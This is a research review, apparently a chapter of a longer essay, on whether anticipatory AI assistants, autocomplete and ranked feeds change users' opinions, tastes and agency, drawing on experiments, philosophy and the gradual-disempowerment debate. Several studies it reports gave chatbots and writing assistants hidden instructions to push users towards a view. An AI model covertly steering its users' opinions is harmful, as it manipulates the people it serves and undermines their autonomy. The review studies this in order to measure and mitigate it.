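In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that continued their text whenever they paused and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in its favour, and a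 critical assistant had the opposite effect. Haste explains part of the effect, since people who finished quickly were affected most, but those who took four to six minutes were also swayed by their assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone.

That study didn't measure opinions beforehand. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later did so in one of two experiments, which involved 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). They recorded people's views weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who got slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted their views towards the slant, while the control group's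 views didn't change. Warning people about the bias made no difference. In the other experiment, on standardised tests in education, opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words shifted their opinions.

Some participants in the experiment on testing read the assistant's arguments as a list before they wrote, and their opinions moved less. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of anticipation, because the arguments are much the same and only their delivery differs. Interviews suggest why the timing might matter. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had just used a slanted assistant. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers judged the suggested idea and built on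 it instead of searching their memory for one of their own. They felt fully in control because they could delete anything. In logs of 1,291 sessions, topics that the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essay, including in text people wrote themselves. But the assistant bases its suggestions on what people have already typed, so the logs can't fully separate its influence from theirs.

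If this account is right, a suggestion may be less likely to change a person's preference than to give her one where she had none. If a woman hasn't yet thought about where to go in May and her assistant proposes a beach, she will start by asking herself whether she likes that beach.

### Writing that grows more alike

Suggestions can change people's writing even when they aren't slanted towards an opinion. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some participants got unrequested suggestions from GPT-4o, which tended to suggest pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. In this group, GPT-4o's words made up about half of the Indian participants' texts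 and 42% of the Americans'. With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

This is a failure of prediction, because the model suggested what a typical writer in its training data would put next, and people accepted the suggestion although it didn't fit them well. A keyboard trained on someone's own messages might preserve her style better. The study also doesn't show that anybody came to like pizza more, since accepting a word can be quicker than typing another.

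Researchers have trouble measuring how similar texts are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that a common similarity score varies with the length of the texts. Agarwal and colleagues used this score, but their groups wrote texts of similar length, so the problem probably had little effect on their result. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) concludes that controlled studies only partly support the claim that AI makes writing more uniform. In one study it cites, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike.

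Even when people's wants stay the same, a platform that learns from their writing can be misled if they accept words a machine wrote for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs stating their own political opinions, based on a rating, notes or a paragraph they had supplied. Asked to edit each paragraph until it reflected their view, they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. A platform that used such texts to learn about the people who sent them would partly be studying its own wording. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which predictive text that leaned positive led people to write more favourable reviews. If a travel site ranked hotels by reviews written this way, the predictive text would influence the rankings.

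### Switching a feed on and off

Unlike the writing assistants in those experiments, a social media feed learns its users' habits. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested the influence of personalized ranking by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead. These users saw a different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations found little evidence that either limits people to content they already agree with.

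Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, summarise these null results and offer a reason to doubt them. If a feed affects people when they start using it, removing it later may not reverse that effect. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative opinions. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on opinion. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

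The accounts people followed help explain the difference. People new to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later returned to the chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This resembles the loop in the table, except that the change is partly in the list of accounts people follow, not only in their tastes. This explanation isn't certain, because only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose that setting may differ in ways the study couldn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

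It is also unclear how much of the effect came from prediction. X's ranking showed more conservative posts to everyone, including Democrats, whereas a system that showed people posts matching their own leanings should make their views diverge. An editor who picked the same slanted posts for every reader might have produced much the same shift. But some evidence suggests that personal leanings played a part, since opinions moved mainly among Republicans and independents, who were more inclined to agree.

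### A chatbot that argued quietly

People in the autocomplete experiments had to write about the subject on which the assistant was biased, but in ordinary life that subject may rarely come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied this situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features and paid 3,160 American voters to use it, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more. During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

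In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument would have moved support by 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation would have moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose habits created more openings saw its arguments more than twice as often, but their support moved no further.

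The comparison is slightly biased against covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The covert persuasion also didn't go entirely unnoticed, since users of that version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

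Users began these conversations themselves, so the chatbot mostly answered requests. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard anything about basic income. Velez and colleagues then had the platform take more initiative, adding an economics story to each user's daily digest and suggested conversation topics to the home page. Within three weeks, the share had risen to 60%. A feed or a booking assistant chooses the subject every time, so it would rarely lack a chance to steer users, though its influence might be easier to detect.

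### How much prediction adds

In standard deviations, the average changes in attitude compare as follows:

| What people got | Who started it | When researchers measured opinion | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted autocomplete in one short post (Jakesch and colleagues) | The system | Soon after writing | About 0.2 |
| X's ranked feed, switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | The system | After about 7 weeks | 0.12 |
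| X's ranked feed, switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | Not applicable | After about 7 weeks | 0.02, not significant |
| Covert remarks by a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | The user, though the chatbot raised the topic | After 8 weeks | 0.03 |
| One open argument with a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | The researchers | Immediately | 0.36 |

The topics and questions differ, so the size of the effects is more informative than the order of the rows. Velez and colleagues compare their covert effect to the small effect of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate. They also asked about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing, which counts against the idea that slight influence must add up. Small shifts can still matter when they are all in the same direction. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the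 possibility that one biased model with many users could sway a whole population. That danger comes from the model's bias and its number of users, and would exist even if the model knew nothing about them.

Accurate prediction alone probably does little to change what people want, because a system that proposes exactly what someone was about to choose leaves her preference unchanged. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Platforms influence people when their suggestions differ from what people would have chosen. That difference can come from a company's slant or a guess based on the average user, neither of which depends on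 knowing the particular person. It can also come from exaggerating what the platform knows about her, as when a 55% taste for beaches became a feed of nothing else.

On this evidence, prediction adds at most a modest amount to the influence the same content would have without it, at least on political opinions over a few weeks. The effect is probably larger when people have no settled view and when their choice has a lasting result, such as an account they keep following. Tastes in holidays or music might change more easily than views on Ukraine, but none of these experiments measured such tastes.

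None of these studies varied prediction alone. *Tailored to you* (2026) came fairly close. It had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice every day for five days, and found that personalised versions changed how they sought advice and shared information. But these people were making requests rather than having their needs anticipated, and the findings concern how they used the AI, not their tastes. A better test would give some travellers suggestions based on their own behaviour and others suggestions meant for a stranger. After six months, both groups would choose a trip without suggestions and say whether they were happy with what they now liked. If the first group had narrower tastes than the second, prediction itself would be the likely cause.

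## Whether good anticipation can still reduce agency

Most of the harms described so far depend on a flaw in the platform, such as treating a click as proof of what the user wants, favouring hotels that pay commission, or failing when the user needs it. Suppose engineers fix these flaws, so that the woman's assistant predicts what she would want after careful thought, works only for her and never goes offline. She no longer needs planning skill to check its work, so it isn't obvious that she loses anything by letting it run her weekends.

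In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem with following custom. He gave three reasons why a person shouldn't simply do what is customary. First, the experience behind the custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. Second, the custom may be sound but not suit the person. Third, even if it is sound and suitable, following it merely because it is the custom won't develop the person's own judgement. A perfect assistant would give sound advice that fits its user, so only the third reason would apply.

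Put as an argument, the worry goes like this:

1. Agency includes forming aims, as well as having them met.
2. A system that acts on a want before a person has formed it takes away an occasion to form it.
3. People need such occasions to develop and keep the ability to form aims.
4. So even a perfect service can leave a person with less agency.

The conclusion is only that good anticipation can reduce agency. To show that it will, a critic also has to show that the assistant removes a large share of these occasions and that other occasions don't replace them.

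### Why it might matter who forms the aim

Suppose two women spend the same happy weekend in Lisbon, but one planned it and the other found it already arranged. Anyone who thinks a life goes well when people get what they want will consider them equally well off. Mill accepted that someone might be guided "in some good path" without using any judgement, but he asked what such a person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them. The example is forceful, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about how the weekend went.

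Choosing a career is a harder case for that person. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that the woman's son will be happiest as a civil engineer, and enrols him on a course. Many people who wouldn't mind the assistant choosing his socks would object to this. Part of their objection may come from a habit of distrusting predictions, which is sensible in real life but irrelevant here because we have assumed the prediction is right. But a man who chose engineering over music for his own reasons can reconsider those reasons when he has a bad year. The son knows only that the assistant was right about him, though he may find reasons of his own later, as people whose parents pushed them into a trade often do.

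Apologies are different again. Suppose the woman forgets her father's birthday, and the assistant sends him exactly what she would have written after an hour's thought. She hasn't apologised, because apologising involves recognising that she hurt him. He partly wants her to do this herself, and on reflection she would want that too, so no message sent without her can fully match what they want. If the assistant only drafts the message, and she reads it, sees that it is what she means and sends it, much less of the apology is missing.

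In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, separates this kind of problem from the common complaints that handing tasks to assistants dehumanises people, weakens their minds and takes away their freedom. His subtler concern is that it may degrade virtues people need in dealing with one another. Danaher was writing about phone assistants that search, schedule and send messages, mostly on request. The distinction matters even more when the assistant acts first, because the unsent apology is a loss even to someone whose reasoning and freedom are intact. *The Code That Binds Us*, a later framework for judging relationships between people and AI assistants, likewise treats benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care as separate values, so an assistant could do well on benefit and badly on autonomy.

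### Wants that people already have

Anticipation often doesn't deprive a person of the chance to form a want, because they formed it long ago. A butler who brings tea at four without being asked is acting on a preference his employer has had for years. Clark and Chalmers (1998) suggest in *The extended mind* that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might even count as holding part of that customer's desire.

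A repeat grocery order is similar. The woman chose oat milk once, and the order repeats her choice every week. If she had to pick up the carton herself, she would have about fifty chances a year to reconsider. A perfect assistant would predict when she was going to change her mind and switch the order that week. She would get the right milk without having reconsidered the choice herself.

Someone given a playlist of songs she has never heard can't have wanted those particular songs, only music to cook to. Radio stations have always chosen songs for people, and each new song lets listeners find out whether they like it. A suggested trip to Porto might also start her thinking about a city she had never considered. Suggestions can therefore give people chances to form new wants, as well as take such chances away. They do the former imperfectly, since the writers who used slanted autocomplete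 tended to judge the idea in front of them instead of looking for their own.

*Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, which promotes philosophy among technologists, describes four things a technology can do to a person's judgement. It can augment her judgement, configure the choices available to her, simulate her judgement by producing options she didn't think of but can still choose among, or replace it by carrying out a decision and leaving her nothing to choose. On this account, the playlist mainly simulates her taste, and a finished booking replaces her decision. According to the essay, replacement may only move judgement elsewhere, as when pilots supervise an autopilot, but there is also a risk that people could keep the status of autonomous individuals while losing the habits that autonomy requires.

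When someone has not decided what she wants, it is unclear what an accurate prediction would be. Suppose the woman is torn between going to Lisbon and staying home to paint the kitchen. There may be no fact yet about which she wants, because she would settle it by deciding. If the assistant books Lisbon, it gives her an aim instead of predicting one. Someone could reply that her brain already determines the outcome, so a good enough assistant could calculate it. Even then, the assistant would be predicting a decision she would have made by thinking, and the booking makes that thinking unnecessary. Prediction is easiest where her character or habits have already settled the matter, and in those cases she usually loses the least by not deciding for herself.

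### Choosing as exercise

Mill thought that people's mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, gather information, decide and have the firmness to keep to his decision, while someone who lets the world choose for him only needs to be able to imitate. Ess (2025) similarly calls judgement and decision-making virtues, meaning capacities that people have to cultivate and practise to exercise well.

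Research on skill decay supports the comparison with muscles for skills such as flying an aircraft, but it didn't test whether people can lose the ability to form aims. Even if the comparison holds for choosing, a moderate amount of delegation looks harmless. If choosing is one general ability, the woman can maintain it by deciding how to bring up her son and how to vote, whoever plans her weekends. If it is many separate abilities, she loses only the ability to choose how to spend her weekends, which she no longer needs.

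A critic has two good answers. First, a general assistant may take over nearly every kind of choice, leaving people little practice at choosing. Second, small choices prepare people for large ones. A seventeen-year-old who picks a bad hostel learns, with little at stake, what bothers him and what he can put up with, before he has to choose a career or a partner. As with lost practice at planning, the argument is stronger for young people than for adults who already know what they want.

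Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* defines immaturity as being unable to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. Kant blames laziness and cowardice, not a lack of intelligence, for adults remaining immature. "I need not think, so long as I can pay," says the immature person, who has a book to understand for him, a spiritual adviser to have a conscience for him and a doctor to judge his diet. Handing over his conscience is more troubling than following the doctor's diet, because he gives up what he would use to judge the adviser. A person on the diet can still decide whether a longer life is worth the restrictions.

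Kant thinks people grow fond of this condition until it is almost second nature. Without their guidance, they would hesitate to jump over even the narrowest ditch, because they aren't used to moving freely. But he thinks they would learn to walk after a few falls, and that they mostly lack the courage to try because their guardians have exaggerated the danger. A loyal assistant wouldn't frighten anyone, but it would prevent the falls people would learn from. Kant's diagnosis also fits the woman better than her son, because she decided to hand over her weekends and could resolve to take them back, while he has never faced a decision that required resolve.

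### Which choices carry the value

The cases differ in whether the person had already formed the want and in whether it matters that she acts herself:

| Case | Had the person formed the want? | Does it matter who does it? | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler brings the usual tea | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Repeat grocery order | Yes, though she might have reconsidered | Rarely | Very small |
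| Playlist of new songs | Only in general terms | Sometimes | Small, but larger for someone still discovering her taste |
| Apology sent for her | No | Yes | Large, even if it happens once |
| Career chosen for her son | No | Yes | Large, because it shapes what he will want later |

The loss of agency depends little on how much thinking the assistant saves. Comparing broadband contracts takes an evening, but hardly anyone would lose anything important by skipping it. Deciding to forgive a brother may take only a minute, yet delegating that decision would be a greater loss. The choices most worth making oneself seem to be those that commit a person to someone or something or help settle what she will care about. People will disagree about particular cases, since a keen cook may care as much about choosing vegetables as another person does about choosing a school.

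The whole argument faces a problem, because a perfect assistant gives the woman what she would want on reflection. If she would want to apologise to her father herself, an assistant that does it for her has made a mistake. A better one would have reminded her of the birthday and left the rest to her. A perfect assistant would therefore take away only the choices she wouldn't mind losing. A critic who calls that a loss has to claim that the ability to choose matters even for people who don't value it. Mill claimed this, and he thought the greatest obstacle to his view was that most people were indifferent to developing themselves. Readers who find the claim paternalistic can reasonably reject the argument, at least for adults.

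They can't stop so easily in her son's case. He hasn't yet settled which choices he wants to make for himself, and what he ends up wanting will depend partly on what the assistant leaves him to do. An assistant that tries to serve the man he will become also helps shape that man, so loyalty to him doesn't clearly determine what it should do.

Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, offer another way to detect a loss. Their book, *Reengineering Humanity* (2018), examines how technology and social arrangements together shape people. In a related chapter, *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Reengineered*, they compare people with "simple machines", which are programmed, fully predictable and lack capabilities such as common sense, sociality and free will. They argue that if people consistently behave like simple machines, we might need to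 evaluate the surroundings that produce this behaviour.

A perfect assistant needs a highly predictable user, but people are predictable for different reasons. A woman who visits her father on every birthday because she loves him would be no freer if she sometimes tossed a coin to decide. Her predictability is more worrying if she goes wherever the calendar sends her and would have gone just as readily somewhere else. Frischmann and Selinger's comparison seems to condemn any perfect assistant, but although it usefully prompts us to ask why someone has become predictable, it can't provide the answer.

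### If the assistant is part of the mind

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the woman and her assistant are separate. Clark and Chalmers argue that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and the notebook is part of his mind. If a perfect assistant is part of the woman's mind in the same way, then its decision to go to Lisbon is her decision, and she has lost no agency.

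Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook a clear case. Otto rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get the information, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there. A perfect assistant might share the first three features, but the woman never accepted the idea of going to Lisbon, because the assistant arrived at it without her. This is a reason to treat the two cases differently, though not a conclusive one. Clark and Chalmers call the requirement of past acceptance arguable, since people might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception.

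A better reply is that even if the assistant is part of her mind, much of what happens in a mind isn't an exercise of agency. A smoker's craving is part of his mind, but it can lead him to light a cigarette without deciding to. If a process in the brain can bypass a person's judgement, so can one in her phone. Otto's notebook also does less for him than the assistant would for her. It supplies an address when he looks for one, but he decides for himself to see the exhibition.

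In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose the term "midtended" for creative processes that combine a person with generative AI. These processes fall between what the person directs from within and what they extend into outside tools. Most such AI answers prompts, but the category also suits an aim that an assistant proposes and its user adopts. It doesn't specify how much of the aim has to come from the user.

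The idea of an extended mind may constrain platforms more than it excuses them. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that quietly changed how an assistant ranks a user's options would be altering that user's mind.

### More time for larger choices

Many people defend delegation by arguing that it frees them for more important things. The Cosmos Institute essay cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that civilization advances as people become able to do a greater number of important things without thinking about them. Lia DiBello wrote in an essay for Pew Research Center that technology has always freed people to make higher-order decisions by taking over more mundane thinking.

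This defence is clearly right about a washing machine, which only does laundry. A general assistant has no such natural limit. If the woman uses her free evening to consider changing jobs, a perfect assistant may already have found the job and drafted the application. It can anticipate her other large choices in the same way. The defence therefore works only if she or the assistant's maker limits what it anticipates.

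The defence is strong with such a limit. The gain in agency is greatest for people with little time or energy. A man who looks after a sick parent at night may not be able to pursue any aims of his own until someone else handles the paperwork.

### Approving a choice afterwards

Two philosophical accounts of autonomy support a different defence. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. On his view, a person acts freely when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, and it matters little where that desire came from. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He added that other people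 must not subvert this reflection by manipulation or deceit, a condition that a loyal assistant meets. If the woman wakes up to find Lisbon booked, thinks it over and is glad to want the trip, on either view the trip can be fully hers.

This is a good answer for any single choice but a weaker one for a lifetime of such choices, because people must be able to reflect in order to approve of them, and reflection may need practice. Dworkin's definition describes this ability to reflect, which critics fear people will lose.

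Approving an option is also less of a choice than it may appear. Suppose the woman could take 50 trips in May and, on reflection, would be glad of any of 20. By approving the one her assistant booked, she confirms only that it is among the 20. The assistant decided which of the 20 she would take. Jamais Cascio, a forecaster who also wrote for Pew, expects this to be the most common situation by 2035. He thinks people will have full control over which option they take, but only from a range that a system provides, and will wrongly believe they are in control. In his view, the loss can be minor if they can choose something outside that range.

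Cascio also imagines people who know they aren't in control and like it that way, because the machines decide better. Kant would have objected, because he thought people could postpone their own enlightenment for a while, but that renouncing it completely violated the rights of mankind. That seems too strict, since monks and soldiers give up large areas of choice without ceasing to be agents. But they usually commit as adults who have made choices before and know roughly what they are giving up.

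### Nobody ever chose alone

Parents, schools, prices and laws shaped people's aims long before software did. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, even Aristotle's school depended on scrolls, maps and instruments that affected what its members could think about. David Weinberger told Pew that the idea of autonomy as an agent surveying the facts, forming a desire and acting on it is "a pretty corrupt concept".

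This defeats any version of the argument that requires people to form their aims free of influence, but Mill's doesn't. He thought it absurd to live as though nobody had learned anything before you were born, and he wanted the young to be taught the results of human experience. He asked only that adults interpret this experience for themselves.

Older influences were so imperfect that they usually forced people to make up their own minds. The advice the woman gets from friends and guidebooks is contradictory, often late, and based on little knowledge of what she is thinking. She has to decide for herself, if only to settle the disagreement. A perfect assistant would leave her no disagreement to settle. Frischmann and Selinger end their book by asking how to sustain "the freedom to be off", in a passage quoted in Linux Journal's *Engineers vs. Re-engineering*. They mean the freedom to live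 and develop in surroundings that nobody has fully determined in advance. If they are right, ordinary advice is valuable partly because it is incomplete.

### When everybody delegates

Choices that do no harm individually can do harm together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's last travel agency has 1,000 customers and needs 400 to stay open. The customers switch to perfect assistants one at a time, and each saves an evening a year. The agency stays open after the first 600 leave, but closes when one more does, and the 399 who preferred it lose it. Anyone who later wants to learn the trade will have nobody nearby to teach them.

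*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a far larger argument of this kind about how AI in general affects economies, cultures and states. Anticipatory platforms are only a small part of its subject. The paper starts from the observation that these three systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and ideas can't spread without human minds. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

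If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such institutions to states that depend on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily than states that depend on taxes. When people lose influence in one system, they can also lose it in others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect staff elsewhere. Competition speeds this up, much as in Vinge's argument, because firms that keep people in charge may lose to firms that don't.

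Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even when every AI system does exactly what it is instructed to do. For example, the woman's assistant follows her instructions and finds her the cheapest flight, while the airline's system follows the airline's instructions and cuts the staff who used to answer her calls. Their argument therefore applies even if personal assistants are perfect.

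Mill's concern is lost ability, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of leverage, which even people who judge their own interests well would suffer if nobody needed their work or consent. But the two losses may reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon take over, which makes the takeover more likely. Selinger and Frischmann connect the losses through politics. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the Promise of Technological Outsourcing*, they argue that democracies need citizens who are capable of "thoughtful, independent judgment", and not just well informed. If assistants accurately worked out everyone's political aims for them, elections would still record what people want, but fewer voters could tell when the assistants had stopped being accurate.

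The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum. The notes argue that all of humanity would be unlikely to lose power if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. Wages might disappear, but people would still own the capital, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. The notes consider it more likely that a small group of owners and officials would hold most of the power. They guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

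This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to the woman planning her weekends, who is unlikely to be among the owners. Another objection in the notes is that handing over decisions may not be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they could. This is the argument for the perfect assistant on a larger scale, and Mill's reply to both is that it also matters what people become.

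A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* has answered part of this criticism in a LessWrong discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The co-author argues that even if everyone had a fully loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that need collective action. In an arms race between small states, for example, cleverer diplomats might negotiate a settlement or find cleverer ways to commit to threats. The co-author isn't certain, and says the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, a question on which nobody has good evidence yet.

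Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects protest, political movements and a stubborn dislike of being pushed, any of which could slow or reverse the trend. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

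Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think economic, cultural and political pressures would combine to weaken it. Jedlička is probably right that people will resist losing their jobs or their votes. His case is weaker for the kind of delegation this argument began with, such as letting a platform plan a weekend, because people are most likely to object to a loss they can see, and they have little reason to look for one when the service works perfectly.

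Another reason for calm in the Alignment Forum notes is that the process is gradual, so people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then, with help from powerful AI. That would work if those who notice the problem still have the ability and leverage to act. Kant thought no generation had the right to bind the next to a fixed set of religious doctrines, because later people must remain able to correct what they inherit. The woman could still take back her weekends if she regretted handing them over, but her son's generation would have to take back tasks they had never done, from institutions that might no longer need their agreement.

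## Designs and rules meant to preserve skill and choice

Taking a task back is hard for people who have lost the skill or never had it, so most remedies are designed to work earlier. Some make people think before they accept an offer. Others limit when an assistant may step in, keep people practising, or give them an alternative to the personalised service. Researchers have mostly tested the first kind, because an experiment can measure the result within an hour.

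### Thinking before accepting

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people work on a problem before they take a machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to swap to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

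When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced a forcing step. On the same questions, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately, 27% with a forcing step, and 49% with no AI. The forcing steps therefore recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. The three steps worked about equally well, which gives no reason to think that deciding first is better than waiting. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people did about as well with a forcing step as without one.

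This experiment gives only mild support to the reputation forcing functions have for being unpopular. People found the systems that used them more complex, but weren't significantly less willing to use those systems often. A bigger problem for designers is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings may drop the ones that help. Some users do object strongly. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, one participant rejected friction outright and copied the AI's output word for word when there was none. The paper suggests that people resist friction most when they see it as a threat to their efficiency.

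Results have been weaker for longer pieces of work. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some people had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. This didn't protect them from its errors, and they relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first, perhaps to make up for the extra effort. The paper recommends using such steps only when the AI's confidence is low, though that would miss errors it makes with high confidence.

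*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. After seeing a draft, they had to identify an assumption behind the plan, consider what would happen if a step failed, do both, or just click "Proceed". None of the prompts clearly beat clicking "Proceed". The question about assumptions beat the what-if question in a simple comparison, but did worse after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. People rated the combination most helpful, although they caught no more errors with it.

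Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction with 24 people. One required prompts of at least 20 words, another limited the chatbot to one sentence at a time, and a third blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. All six made short writing tasks slower and more laborious, and made people feel the result was more their own. The effects on memory were uneven. Chen and Gero conclude that friction can help when the effort goes into the task, but gets in the way when it goes into operating the interface.

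The largest recent test is *Who Thinks First?* by Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), who mostly work at Google DeepMind. In the study, 398 people wrote an essay on the four-day working week, then judged without AI eight short passages, half of them flawed. One group had an ordinary chatbot while writing. Another began with a tutoring chatbot and could unlock the ordinary one by stating a position and supporting it with an argument. In a third group, the ordinary chatbot unlocked for each person after the same delay as for someone in the second group, regardless of what the person in the third group had written.

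| While writing, people had | Time writing | Time judging passages | Messages to the chatbot | Essay text copied from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | None | None |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 3.4 | 47% |
| Unlock by arguing | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 7.7 | 27% |
| Unlock by timer | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 5.4 | 25% |

People who had to argue first and people who only had to wait both copied much less than people with the ordinary chatbot, so the delay or the tutoring probably made the difference, rather than the demand for an argument. Arguing first may have made people quicker at judging the passages, but they were no more accurate. Those who argued first reported more effort than people with the ordinary chatbot, but no more frustration, and took about the same time overall. The comparison with the group that only waited is imperfect, because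 Su and colleagues recruited that group later and a software fault stopped 14 of its 94 members from getting the unlock.

Each of these experiments lasted a single session, and people either requested the help or always received it as part of the task. An assistant that acts unasked gives people no time to think first. It could give the woman that time if it told her that she has a free weekend in May, asked what she would like to do, and only then showed her the hotel it has found. She would do some of the noticing and choosing herself, but she would lose much of the convenience that made her want the assistant.

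### Letting people set the terms

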